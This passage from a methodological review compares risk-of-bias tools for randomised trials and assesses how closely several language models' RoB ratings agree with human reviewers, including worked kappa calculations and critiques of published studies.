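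Armijo-Olivo and colleagues propose a bank of ratings by qualified experts that all reviewers could use. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest a central database. Either would make published ratings more consistent, but shared ratings can still be wrong.

### ROBUST-RCT and the case for a simpler tool

Some researchers think RoB 2 is too complicated to be reliable. *Development of ROBUST-RCT* (Wang, Keitz and colleagues, 2025) points out that junior team members often do the rating. They have to answer up to seven signalling questions in a domain and interpret phrases such as "deviations from the intended intervention that arose because of the trial context". The paper also cites studies showing that few reviewers outside Cochrane use RoB 2 and that those who do often misapply it.

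Their alternative has six core items, each with two steps, and eight optional items. For blinding of participants, for example, the reviewer first decides whether the participants were blinded, from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". The reviewer then decides how much risk of bias resulted, from "definitely low" to "definitely high". There is no "unclear" option. A team can let junior members complete the first step and leave the second to someone more experienced, except for missing data, where the procedure differs.

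For missing data, the team can either set percentage thresholds in advance or wait until the meta-analysis and test whether the combined result would still hold if the missing participants had fared worse than the others.

A panel of 19 chose the items from a list of 29. Its criteria included whether trial reports usually contain the necessary information and whether non-experts can judge the item easily. Choosing items this way favours reliability but may exclude real sources of bias that are hard to judge. The panel left unequal use of additional treatments out of the core items partly because junior reviewers would struggle to judge it. After four of the first five junior testers got a core item on whether trialists had analysed participants in their assigned groups wrong, the panel dropped the item and covered part of the problem under missing data.

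Wang and colleagues tested drafts of the tool in interviews with 15 junior reviewers, each of whom rated one trial. They compared the reviewers' answers with their own and report that junior reviewers could assess the final core items correctly. This is evidence that people can understand the tool, but the interviews did not measure agreement between independent teams. Vidor, Casiraghi and de Souza later tried the tool on nine studies with human reviewers and language models, and they describe their study as the first evaluation of the tool's reliability.

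### The reply from a developer of RoB 2

Jonathan Sterne, who co-developed RoB 2, calls the new tool a backwards step. In *Assessing risk of bias in randomized trials*, slides from an October 2025 talk, Sterne (2025) argues that the tool is less simple than it looks. To rate the blinding item, a reviewer must consider whether participants were blinded, whether their expectations affected the outcome and whether they sought other treatments, and then combine the answers. RoB 2 makes this kind of work explicit through its signalling questions and rules.

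Sterne also disputes what ROBUST-RCT counts as a risk of bias. One of his examples is a trial that compares an invasive heart procedure with conservative treatment, in which 40% of the conservative group have the procedure during follow-up. This fits ROBUST-RCT's definition of an additional treatment that could influence the outcome. But if the question is about the effect of *assigning* patients to one approach or the other, later changes of treatment can be part of that effect. Sterne thinks departures from the protocol during follow-up generally do not bias the estimate of it. He plans to make this clearer in the next version of RoB 2, which will refer to "protocol deviations" instead of "deviations from intended intervention".

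He also objects that optional items could make ratings less reliable if teams choose different ones, and that without an overall rating it is unclear how reviewers should use the results in GRADE. He sees no meaningful way to set a percentage threshold for missing data, because different thresholds lead to different judgements and the risk of bias depends on why the data are missing.

These arguments are mainly about validity, meaning whether a tool captures real bias. Sterne gives no new figures on agreement, so the low kappas for RoB 2 still hold. His point about thresholds is sound in principle, but Crocker's team found that they could not apply RoB 2 consistently to 860 results without setting thresholds. Users of either tool may therefore end up with local rules for missing data. If a team rates missing data trial by trial, ROBUST-RCT requires it to set its rule beforehand, whereas a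 team using RoB 2 may discover only partway through a review that it needs one.

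## How closely do language models match human reviewers on randomised trials?

Before language models, reviewers could get draft RoB 1 ratings from RobotReviewer, a machine-learning tool trained on a fairly small set of examples made for this task. A language model needs no such training and will attempt to apply whichever risk-of-bias tool the prompt describes. In most tests so far, models have given a trial the same overall rating as human reviewers 40% to 60% of the time, with kappas mostly between 0.1 and 0.4. Nearly all these figures are for models released between 2023 and early 2025, and the newest general-purpose model with published results is GPT-5, from August 2025.

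### Eight studies and their overall results

Most teams compared the models' ratings with those of the original review authors. In *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 2 for 100 trials from 78 Cochrane reviews. They gave the model the text of each article and, where one existed, a shortened protocol or registry record. The prompt explained the RoB 2 rules without naming the tool, to reduce the chance that the model would repeat published ratings from its training text. The researchers ran the assessment three times for each trial and used the most common rating.

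Taneri (2025), in *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with Cochrane authors on 84 trials, 60 of them from one review of exercise for Parkinson's disease. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, uploaded 29 full articles to o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model that reasons in steps before it answers. They merged the ratings "some concerns" and "high", so the model only had to choose between two levels.

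For *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (2025), Rose, Bidonde and colleagues took 75 trials, each from a different Cochrane review, and pasted only the methods section of each into GPT-4o. ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words when they wrote their protocol, and they kept to the plan after that limit was removed.

Two larger studies compared several models. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek v3, xAI's Grok 3 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 in spring 2025. The models used RoB 1 to rate 100 trials from Cochrane reviews and RoB 2 to rate 100 trials from meta-analyses in leading medical journals, based on the article and any available protocol. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Evaluation of Risk-of-Bias* (Nagao and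 Kawakita) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 180 articles. The reference ratings came from reviews in an obstetrics and gynaecology journal.

Two teams also produced their own human ratings. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) had three trained reviewers rate 46 trials. They used six trials to refine the prompt and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the other 40. In the study by Gandhi and colleagues, three reviewers rated the 50 trials without seeing the published ratings or o3's.

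| Study | Model | Trials and tool | Reference standard | Same overall rating | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2 | 100, RoB 2 | Review authors | 41% | 0.22, weighted |
| Rose and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75, RoB 1 | Review authors | 51% | 0.22, plain |
| Taneri | GPT-4o | 84, RoB 2 | Review authors | 59% | 0.51, weighted |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Four models | 100, RoB 1 | Review authors | – | 0.27 to 0.39, plain* |
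| Nyrhi and colleagues | Four models | 100, RoB 2 | Review authors | – | 0.06 to 0.13, plain |
| Lai and colleagues | o3-mini-high | 29, RoB 2 (two levels) | Review authors | 79%, 86% (two runs) | – |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20, RoB 2 (assignment) | Own panel | 65% | – |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20, RoB 2 (adherence) | Own panel | 70% | – |
| Gandhi and colleagues | o3 | 50, RoB 2 | Own panel | 46% | 0.23, weighted |
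| Nagao and Kawakita | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 180, RoB 2 | Review authors | 43% | – |
| Nagao and Kawakita | GPT-4o | 180, RoB 2 | Review authors | 45% | – |
| Nagao and Kawakita | GPT-5 | 180, RoB 2 | Review authors | 60–62% | 0.36–0.40 |

*Across the seven RoB 1 items, not for an overall rating.

These results are well below those of *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials (2024)*, an early test on 30 trials. It used a modified version of RoB 1, and kappas for single items ranged from 0.54 to 0.96. The results are also below the kappa of about 0.7 that Eisele-Metzger and colleagues assumed when they chose their sample size.

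### How much of the agreement is chance?

Rose and colleagues published the full table of ratings for their 75 trials, so readers can follow the calculation of κ from start to finish.

| Cochrane authors | Model: low | Model: unclear | Model: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Unclear | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| High | 12 | 13 | 28 | 53 |
| **Total** | **24** | **21** | **30** | **75** |

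The model and the authors gave the same rating to 7 + 3 + 28 = 38 trials, or 50.7%. The row and column totals give the chance agreement E:

E = (12 × 24 + 10 × 21 + 53 × 30) / 5,625 = 2,088 / 5,625 = 37.1%

κ = (0.507 − 0.371) / (1 − 0.371) = 0.215

The model's agreement with human reviewers was therefore about a fifth of the way from chance to complete agreement. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.36, so agreement was very probably better than chance, but perhaps only slightly.

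Rose's team compares the 50.7% with earlier estimates of human agreement, which range from 16% to 81%, and concludes that the model did much better than some human reviewers. The 16% figure appears to be the κ of 0.16 from Minozzi's 2020 study, but a κ of 0.16 is not 16% agreement, so this part of the comparison does not hold.

The κ of 0.51 in Taneri's study is the highest in the table, but much of the difference comes from how κ was calculated. The published counts reproduce 0.51 only with squared weights. The same 84 pairs of ratings give 0.40 with linear weights and 0.33 without weights. The unweighted 0.33 is the value to compare with the 0.215 above or with the 0.06 to 0.13 that Nyrhi's team found for RoB 2. Most of Taneri's trials also came from one review, so the model mainly had to match one team's way of applying the tool.

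Percentage agreement that isn't corrected for chance can be even more misleading. In the study by Lai and colleagues, the model matched 73% of the Cochrane authors' 145 domain ratings in its first run and 76% in its second. Because 114 of those ratings were "low", always answering "low" would have scored 79% while missing the other 31. The model picked out 19 of those 31 in its first run.

The same problem affects the overall ratings in the study by Huang and colleagues. For the 20 trials assessed for the effect of *adhering* to treatment, both the panel and the Cochrane authors rated every trial "high". Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 70% of these ratings, while answering "high" every time would have matched all of them. For the effect of *assignment*, the panel rated 15 of 20 trials "some concerns", so giving that answer every time would have matched 75% of the ratings, compared with the model's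 65%.

Some of these errors came from the last step, turning answers to the signalling questions into ratings. The model answered the questions fairly well, matching the panel on 83% of them on average, but it did not always give the domain rating that followed from its answers. When the researchers applied the RoB 2 rules to those answers, agreement on the overall rating for adherence rose from 70% to 90%, and agreement on the domain for deviations from the intended interventions rose from 55% to 95%. Ordinary software can apply such rules without error, so a model doesn't need to do this step. For the assignment trials, agreement with the Cochrane authors rose less, from 57.5% to either 62.5% or 65%, because the paper's tables give different figures.

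### Models and people on the same trials

Whether a model's κ of 0.2 is poor depends on how well human reviewers agree with each other. Nyrhi and colleagues consider their RoB 2 results close to human performance because trained reviewers often reach a κ of only 0.15 to 0.20, but those human figures come from other trials and raters. The comparison is more informative when people and a model rate the same trials, as in Gandhi and colleagues' study. The table shows that study's linearly weighted kappas for each pair of raters.

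| | o3 and panel | Original review authors and panel | o3 and original review authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Deviations from interventions | 0.03 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Selection of the reported result | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| **Overall rating** | **0.23** | **0.36** | **0.14** |

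The panel and the original authors gave the same overall rating to 54% of the trials, while o3 matched the panel on 46% and the original authors on 36%. But with only 50 trials, the confidence intervals overlap considerably (0.00 to 0.43 for o3 and the panel, 0.15 to 0.55 for the original authors and the panel). On three of the five domains, o3 was closer to the panel than the original authors were.

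Panel members agreed with one another on 70% of overall ratings before discussing them (κ 0.56). That is a harder standard for the model to meet, but it measures agreement within one team. A second human team is a fairer comparison because the model had no chance to settle on common rules with the panel. By that standard, o3 was somewhat worse than people, but the gap is smaller than a κ of 0.23 alone might suggest.

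The gap was larger in the study by Huang and colleagues. For the 20 assignment trials, the panel and the Cochrane authors agreed on the overall rating 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the panel 65% of the time and the Cochrane authors 57.5% of the time. The panel's ratings should have been relatively easy for the model to match, because both used only the main text of each article and the researchers had refined the prompt on six trials the panel had rated.

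Huang's team also timed the work. A human reviewer took 31.5 minutes per trial on average, and the model took 1.9 minutes, not including any time for a person to check its answers.

### Agreement by domain

The next table shows the percentage of trials for which the model's rating matched the reference standard in each domain. The figures for o3-mini-high are averages of two runs and use the two-level scale, which makes agreement easier. For Huang's study, the deviations row covers only the assignment trials.

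| | GPT-4o (Taneri) | GPT-5 (Nagao and Kawakita) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Cochrane authors (Huang and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, panel (Huang and colleagues) | o3-mini-high (Lai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | 73% | 76% | 75% | 85% | 62% |
| Deviations from interventions | 44% | 69% | 58% | 65% | 76% |
| Missing outcome data | 51% | 80% | 70% | 84% | 78% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 58% | 76% | 68% | 76% | 88% |
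| Selection of the reported result | 42% | 47–51% | 74% | 94% | 69% |

Models, like people, tend to do well on the randomisation process. GPT-4o reached 79% agreement (κ 0.54) on randomisation even when Rose and colleagues gave it only the methods section. The exception is o3-mini-high, which did worst on this domain, flagging a problem in 9 of the 22 trials that Cochrane reviewers had rated low risk.

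Deviations from the intended interventions are hard for both models and people to assess. Agreement between o3 and Gandhi's panel had a κ of 0.03, compared with 0.04 among Minozzi's four experienced raters for the effect of assignment.

Selection of the reported result was the domain with the lowest agreement in three studies, by Taneri, by Nagao and Kawakita, and by Eisele-Metzger and colleagues (κ = 0.10). Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with Huang's panel on 94% of trials. Reviewers judging this domain need to know what the trialists had planned, which often means looking outside the article. Huang's reviewers did not, which probably explains much of the high agreement. The model's agreement with the Cochrane authors, who were free to look elsewhere, was 20 percentage points lower.

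For measurement of the outcome, Taneri reports a κ of 0.59, the best of any domain in that study, although only 58% of the ratings were identical. In the published counts, Cochrane authors rated 34 trials "some concerns" on this domain, and GPT-4o rated 22 of those low, 11 high and only one "some concerns". κ could still reach 0.59 because the model matched nearly all the trials that Cochrane authors rated low or high, and the squared weights count a one-step disagreement as mostly agreement.

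Several teams read the models' written reasons to find out what had gone wrong. Lai's team sorted 74 disagreements from both runs. In 55, the model had extracted the same facts as the Cochrane authors but judged them differently, and in the other 19 it had extracted different facts. Bertizzolo's team also traced most disagreements between human reviewers on different Cochrane teams to interpretation.

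Claude 3.5 Sonnet quoted a passage saying that a psychologist had generated the randomisation list with Excel's random-number function, then answered that there was no information on how the trialists had generated the sequence. It also miscounted how many participants had entered or completed some trials, and used the wrong numbers in its later answers on missing data. Claude 2 sometimes assumed that staff had concealed the allocation, or that assessors did not know which treatment participants had received, when the Cochrane authors had found neither.

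### Are models too strict or too lenient?

If a model is too lenient, badly flawed trials can count as sound evidence. If it is too strict, reviewers may exclude sound trials from the main analysis or lower the certainty of the evidence without good reason. The table shows how many trials people and models rated as having a high risk of bias. The counts for the study by Nyrhi and colleagues are calculated from the rates they report for RoB 2, which fit a sample with 20 high-risk trials.

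| Study and model | Rated high by people | Rated high by the model | Rated high by both | Rated high by the model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues, GPT-4o (75 trials) | 53 | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Taneri, GPT-4o (84 trials) | 27 | 40 | 21 | 19 |
| Gandhi and colleagues, o3 (50 trials) | 11 | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues, o3 (100 trials) | 20 | 29 | 11 | 18 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 (100 trials) | 20 | 26 | 10 | 16 |
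| Nyrhi and colleagues, Grok 3 (100 trials) | 20 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues, Gemini Flash 2.0 (100 trials) | 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Language models using RoB 2 more often find too many problems than too few. In two independent studies, o3 found about half of the high-risk trials and wrongly flagged 23% to 31% of the others. In the study by Lai and colleagues, o3-mini-high gave 46 domain ratings above "low" in its first run, compared with 31 from the Cochrane authors, and only 19 of the 46 matched.

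A strict model can still miss trials that human reviewers rate at high risk of bias. Gandhi's panel rated 11 trials high risk, and o3 gave that rating to 5 of them and to 12 others. The original review authors also rated 5 of the 11 high risk, but only one other trial. Only three trials were in both groups of five. o3 rated two of the six it missed as low risk.

Taneri's model did better, finding 21 of 27 high-risk trials (78%). The article gives its sensitivity as 53%, but that is the positive predictive value, the share of the model's "high" ratings that matched the Cochrane authors' (21 of 40).

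Gemini Flash 2.0 had the highest agreement with human reviewers of the four models on RoB 2, with a κ of 0.13 and an AC2 of 0.45, compared with 0.06 and 0.17 for o3. Yet it found only one of the 20 high-risk trials (5%) and missed about half of the trials that reviewers had rated either "some concerns" or "high". By contrast, o3 flagged 96% of those trials, but only because it raised at least some concerns about most of the sample. Choosing a model by κ or AC2 would therefore have meant choosing the one that was worst at flagging bad trials. The kappas were also too imprecise to rank the models, since the confidence intervals for all four included zero.

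Claude 2 was lenient too. It gave few "high" ratings. Claude 2 and the Cochrane authors gave a domain opposite ratings ("low" and "high") in 18 cases, and Claude 2 gave the "low" rating in 16 of them. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues checked all 18 against the trial reports. They agreed with the Cochrane authors in 6 cases and with Claude 2 in none, and would have chosen "some concerns" in the other 12.

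GPT-4o was lenient in one study and strict in the other, so a model doesn't always err in the same direction. Given only the methods sections, it rated 12 trials low that Cochrane authors had rated high. One likely reason is that articles usually report dropout numbers in the results section, which the model wasn't given. The two studies also used different tools, prompts and trials. A team that wants to correct for a model's severity would therefore have to measure it on trials like its own, rather than rely on another study's findings.

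### GPT-5 and newer models

The study by Nagao and Kawakita shows progress most clearly because three models rated the same 180 trials with the same prompt. GPT-5 matched the published overall rating in 60% to 62% of trials, compared with 45% for GPT-4o and 43% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5's κ of 0.36 to 0.40 is similar to the agreement between Gandhi's panel and the original review authors, though that was measured on different trials. There was no similar improvement for selection of the reported result, where agreement was about 50% or slightly below for all three models.

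Newer versions do not always score better. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues finished their tests days before Anthropic launched Claude 3, so they repeated one test with Claude 3 Opus. With the same prompt, the share of matching overall ratings rose from 42% to 45%, while κ fell from 0.28 to 0.19. Both changes are well within the margin of error.

GPT-5 did even better in a study from the US National Library of Medicine. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) used 97 trials from a Cochrane review of mental health care by community workers. For the overall rating, GPT-5 reached a linearly weighted κ of 0.78, compared with 0.44 for o3-mini and 0.42 for the older GPT-3.5. GPT-5's κ for measurement of the outcome was only 0.31.

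The 0.78 is hard to generalise, since all the ratings came from one review team. The review was published in 2023, two years before GPT-5, so its ratings may have been in the model's training text. o3 agreed so little with the published ratings that Gandhi and colleagues could argue it had probably not memorised them, but GPT-5's agreement was too high for the same argument to apply. Liang's team also had GPT-5 check the models' answers against passages retrieved from the trial reports, and found support for only about 64% of GPT-5's own answers. Some of the rest may have had support elsewhere in the reports, because the figure rose when the team retrieved more passages.

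Training a model for the task can also improve it. In *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model that anyone can download, on 4,321 existing RoB 1 ratings. They tested it on 161 new ratings from 24 trials published in 2025. Two experienced reviewers provided the reference standard. Because the test ratings were new, recall of published ratings is not a plausible explanation for the model's score.

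The trained model matched 73% to 74% of the ratings, and the original version 52% to 60%. The improvement is substantial, but always answering "low" would have matched 68%. The task was also easier than in the other studies, because clinicians first picked out the relevant passages for the model and the researchers left out selective reporting.

PubMed searches up to early December 2026 found no validation study of a model released that year, although preprints may exist. Some review teams have nonetheless used recent models. *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Post-COVID-19 Condition*, a 2026 review, used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and other models to draft RoB 2 ratings, and two of its authors rated the trials themselves before seeing the drafts. *Efficacy and Safety of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* used Claude Opus 4.5 to merge drafts from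 four AI systems, including GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 itself, but did not calculate how often the four systems agreed.

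## Why do studies of the same task reach different results?

Much of the difference comes from what a model has to match and how matches are counted. The wording of the prompt seems to matter less. The widest gap is between *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a 2024 study by Honghao Lai and colleagues, and later tests with RoB 2. In the 2024 study, ChatGPT gave the correct rating 84.5% of the time and Claude 89.5%. Nyrhi and colleagues adapted that study's prompt for four newer models and got kappas of only 0.06 to 0.13 for overall RoB 2 ratings.

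This contrast looks larger than it is because of a misreading. The 2024 study's kappas of 0.54 to 0.96 measure agreement between two runs of the same model, but Eisele-Metzger and colleagues cite them as agreement between models and people, and Nyrhi's team appears to do the same.

### What the 2024 study counted as correct

Three senior experts set criteria for a modified version of RoB 1. Their colleagues turned the criteria into a prompt and revised it, using five trials, until the models' answers consistently matched the experts'. The same experts then rated 30 trials by those criteria, and their agreed ratings became the reference standard. The modified RoB 1 offers four answers, from "definitely yes" to "definitely no", which the researchers merged into low and high risk.

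The article doesn't report kappa between models and experts, but it can be calculated from the published rates. The table shows it for three of the ten items, with both runs of each model pooled.

| Item | Rated high by experts | ChatGPT correct | ChatGPT κ | Claude correct | Claude κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding of patients | 40% | 93% | 0.86 | 98% | 0.97 |
| Sequence generation | 63% | 57% | 0.19 | 80% | 0.60 |
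| Missing outcome data | 20% | 78% | 0.13 | 83% | 0.40 |

Five of the ten items concern the blinding of patients, clinicians, data collectors, outcome assessors and analysts. A phrase such as "double-blind" or "open label" can largely determine the ratings for all five. ChatGPT and Claude each got about 93% of the blinding ratings right, but on the other five items ChatGPT averaged 76% and Claude 86%. On missing outcome data, ChatGPT scored slightly below the 80% it would have got by always answering "low".

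Many mistakes came mainly from how the model judged an article rather than from failing to find facts in it. In 30 of the 38 errors on sequence generation, the model correctly noted that the article gave no details but answered "probably yes", although the prompt had told it to answer "probably no" in that case. The researchers think the word "random" in the articles influenced the models' answers.

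### Does a simpler tool help?

Nyrhi's four models did better with RoB 1 (κ 0.27 to 0.39) than with RoB 2, and a good part of the gap is probably due to what was scored. The RoB 1 figures cover seven separate items, while the RoB 2 figures are for the overall rating, which a single wrong domain can change. RoB 1 may also be easier because explicit criteria are simpler to apply than layered judgements. The 2024 study had no overall rating. If it had required a match on all ten items, ChatGPT would have succeeded in 23% of its assessments and Claude in 40%. Rose and colleagues asked for an overall RoB 1 rating and found a κ of 0.22, the same as Claude 2's with RoB 2.

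*Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) also reports a first test of ROBUST-RCT, the simplified tool from 2025. The researchers drew 20 drug trials at random and kept the 9 that met their criteria. Three medical students rated the six core items from the article alone, then agreed on a final rating for each. Four models did the same task with a prompt that explained the tool step by step.

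| Model | AC2 with the students' agreed ratings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.54 to 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.60 | 0.39 to 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.46 | 0.24 to 0.69 |

Before their discussion, the students agreed with one another at a Fleiss' κ of 0.49 (0.30 to 0.68). Comparing this figure with the models' AC2 values does not show that three of the models beat the students, because AC2 here gives 83% credit for ratings one step apart and 50% for ratings two steps apart, while Fleiss' κ gives no credit for either. The 0.49 is also hard to compare with the 0.16 that Minozzi's raters reached with RoB 2, because the 0.16 is for an overall rating and the 0.49 is for separate items.

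The sample is very small: each comparison uses 54 ratings from only nine trials, and ratings of the same trial may well be correlated. Vidor and colleagues describe the work as a feasibility study. It shows that models can follow the new tool, but not that the tool makes them more reliable.

### How much of the paper the model receives

Rose's team supplied only the methods section, while Claude 2 received the full article and often a protocol or registry record, but the two overall kappas were the same. More text therefore doesn't guarantee better agreement, though the studies used different models and tools, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra text is useless.

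Results can also depend on the form in which a model receives a paper. Converting a PDF to plain text drops the figures, including the flow diagram that shows how many participants left a trial. In *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025) give this as one reason their models did badly on incomplete outcome data. GPT-5 Nano, the smaller commercial model they tested, matched only 30% of the published ratings for that item. Vidor's team suspects the same problem with DeepSeek-R1, which converts PDFs to plain text.

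Descamps, Resche‐Rigon and colleagues (2025), in *Variability and Advancements in ChatGPT Risk of Bias Assessments*, ran GPT-4o on 100 trials with and without a commercial framework that converts the full paper to text and applies a fixed evaluation grid. Average agreement with published RoB 2 ratings was 69% with the framework and 39% without it. Agreement on the overall rating was only 40% with the framework and 30% without it, and κ with the framework was 0.01. The framework changes several things at once, so the higher agreement may not come from using the full text. DeepDocs, which makes the framework, is among the authors' affiliations.

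### Different prompts, similar results

Eisele-Metzger and colleagues compare their own test with an earlier one of ChatGPT-4, which covered 157 trials from 34 Cochrane reviews. The earlier test used one prompt with few instructions, one with extensive instructions, and one designed to get the best ratings. The overall kappas were 0.11, 0.16 and 0.17, respectively, with confidence intervals that overlap almost entirely.

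Eisele-Metzger's team also tried three prompts. Claude 2 reached a κ of 0.22 with the main prompt, 0.28 with a version that added step-by-step reasoning, and 0.19 with a minimal one. But it matched the most overall ratings with the minimal prompt (47%, compared with 41% and 42%), so which prompt looks best depends on the statistic. Rose's team found that simple prompts generally worked better than complex ones.

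Software can also write the prompt. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak used GEPA, a program that tries a prompt on example trials with known ratings, has a language model comment on the mistakes, and revises the prompt. GEPA had 30 examples for each RoB 1 item. They then compared the resulting prompts with three hand-written ones, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100 trials from ten published meta-analyses.

| Prompt | Median accuracy across items |
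|---|---|
| Written by GEPA | 0.59 |
| From the 2024 study | 0.49 |
| From Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | 0.42 |
| From a study of complementary medicine | 0.38 |

The GEPA prompts did much better than the others on sequence generation and selective reporting, but worse on incomplete outcome data (39%, compared with 55% to 68%). They had an advantage because they were developed using rated examples, whereas the hand-written prompts came from studies that used other tools or rating scales.

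The 2024 prompt was nearly 90% accurate with an earlier Claude model but about 50% accurate when Li, Mathrani and Susnjak tested it. Their replication was not fair because they counted "probably yes" and "probably no" as "unclear", whereas the 2024 study had counted them as low and high risk. A model that answered "probably yes" for a low-risk trial was therefore marked right in the 2024 study and wrong in theirs. They also merged the five blinding items into two, which gave the easiest items less weight.

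Still, three teams have reused or adapted this prompt, and none has come close to the original figures. Besides Nyrhi's team, Gandhi and colleagues based their RoB 2 prompt on it and found an overall agreement with their panel of κ = 0.23. The prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the high accuracy in 2024.

### Whose ratings count as correct

The choice of reference standard alone can change a study's result. In Gandhi's study, with the same model, prompt and trials, o3's overall ratings matched the panel's 10 percentage points more often than they matched the original review authors'.

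The 2024 study had an unusually favourable reference standard. The people who set it had also written the criteria in the prompt, and neither they nor the models used appendices or registry records. In da Costa's experiment, students given detailed rules agreed almost perfectly, and a prompt that contains the experts' rules gives a model similar help. Most later studies asked models to match many review teams, each with conventions that the model was not given. A review team that writes its own rules into the prompt may therefore get results closer to the 2024 figures, while one that relies on general guidance may get results closer to the later figures.

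### Merged categories and the mix of trials

Merging categories raises percentage agreement even though no rating changes. Rose and colleagues calculated agreement for the same 75 trials in three ways.

| How the ratings are grouped | Agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, unclear, high | 50.7% | 37.1% | 0.22 |
| Low or unclear, high | 64.0% | 45.9% | 0.34 |
| Low, unclear or high | 70.7% | 62.2% | 0.22 |

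Agreement is 20 percentage points higher in the last row than in the first, but nearly all of the increase is chance agreement. Rose's team describes the 70.7% as similar to the highest estimates of agreement between people. Those estimates come from studies with three categories, so the comparison favors the model.

The mix of trials also affects κ, so two studies can report quite different values for a model that is equally good in both. A model that finds 70% of high-risk trials and correctly clears 80% of the others has a κ of 0.50 if half of the trials are at high risk, 0.42 if 20% are, and 0.30 if 10% are.

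A model's accuracy can also look high when most trials in a sample have the same rating. In the sample used by Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 89 of 100 trials were at low risk for selective reporting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 80% of the ratings, with a κ near zero. Always answering "low" would have matched 89%, so the 80% is no evidence that the model could tell the trials apart, although the researchers argue that accuracy is a better guide than κ in such cases. The DeepDocs framework showed a similar pattern for selection of the reported result, with 92% agreement and a κ of −0.03.

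Results also vary by chance, depending on which trials are chosen. Rose's team found that the same model and prompt matched 56% of the ratings for randomisation in the 25 trials used to develop the prompt and 79% in the 75 test trials. Normally, a prompt would be expected to do better on the trials used to develop it.

### Does a model agree with itself?

A language model may give different answers to the same prompt. As *The Evaluation of Generative AI Should Include Repetition to Assess Stability* explains, the model builds its answer word by word, with some randomness in each choice. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Researchers can lower it when they use the model through a programming interface, but usually not in the chat window.

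| Study | Model and task | Same rating twice | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* | ChatGPT, ten items | 84% | See below |
| *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* | Claude, ten items | 87% | See below |
| Rose and colleagues | GPT-4o, overall RoB 1 | 74.7% | 0.62 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Four models, RoB 1 | – | 0.47 to 0.71 |
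| Nyrhi and colleagues | Four models, RoB 2 | – | 0.34 to 0.52 |

The 2024 study's self-agreement kappas appear too high. For sequence generation, ChatGPT gave the same rating twice for 60% of the trials, and the article reports a κ of 0.54. The two runs together contained 22 "high" ratings out of 60, which makes chance agreement about 0.54 and κ about 0.14. Reproducing the published κ requires treating the 30 pairs of ratings as 60, which cuts chance agreement to a quarter of its correct value. The same error reproduces the study's other kappas, such as 0.87 for missing outcome data, where the correct value is about 0.35.

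Even at the lowest temperature, Claude 2 gave the same judgements in all three runs for only 68 of Eisele-Metzger's 100 trials. These stable judgements matched the Cochrane ratings no better than the others did. κ for the overall rating was higher (0.32) in the 32 trials where the runs differed, though that figure is imprecise.

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer reduces random errors but not systematic ones. For example, a model that always takes the word "random" as a sign of proper randomisation will make the same mistake on every run. Suppose a model choosing between two ratings has a 60% chance of being right each time it rates a trial. The majority answer from three runs will be right 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648). If the model is instead always right on 60 trials out of 100 and always wrong on the other 40, its answers never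 change between runs, and the majority is still right on only 60%. On trials where the model is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote lowers this to 35%.

Repetition is more useful for finding ratings that a person should check, especially with two different models. In the 2024 study, only 5 of 300 item ratings were wrong in both runs of both models. But the harder items required a lot of checking. For sequence generation, all four answers agreed for only 13 of the 30 trials.

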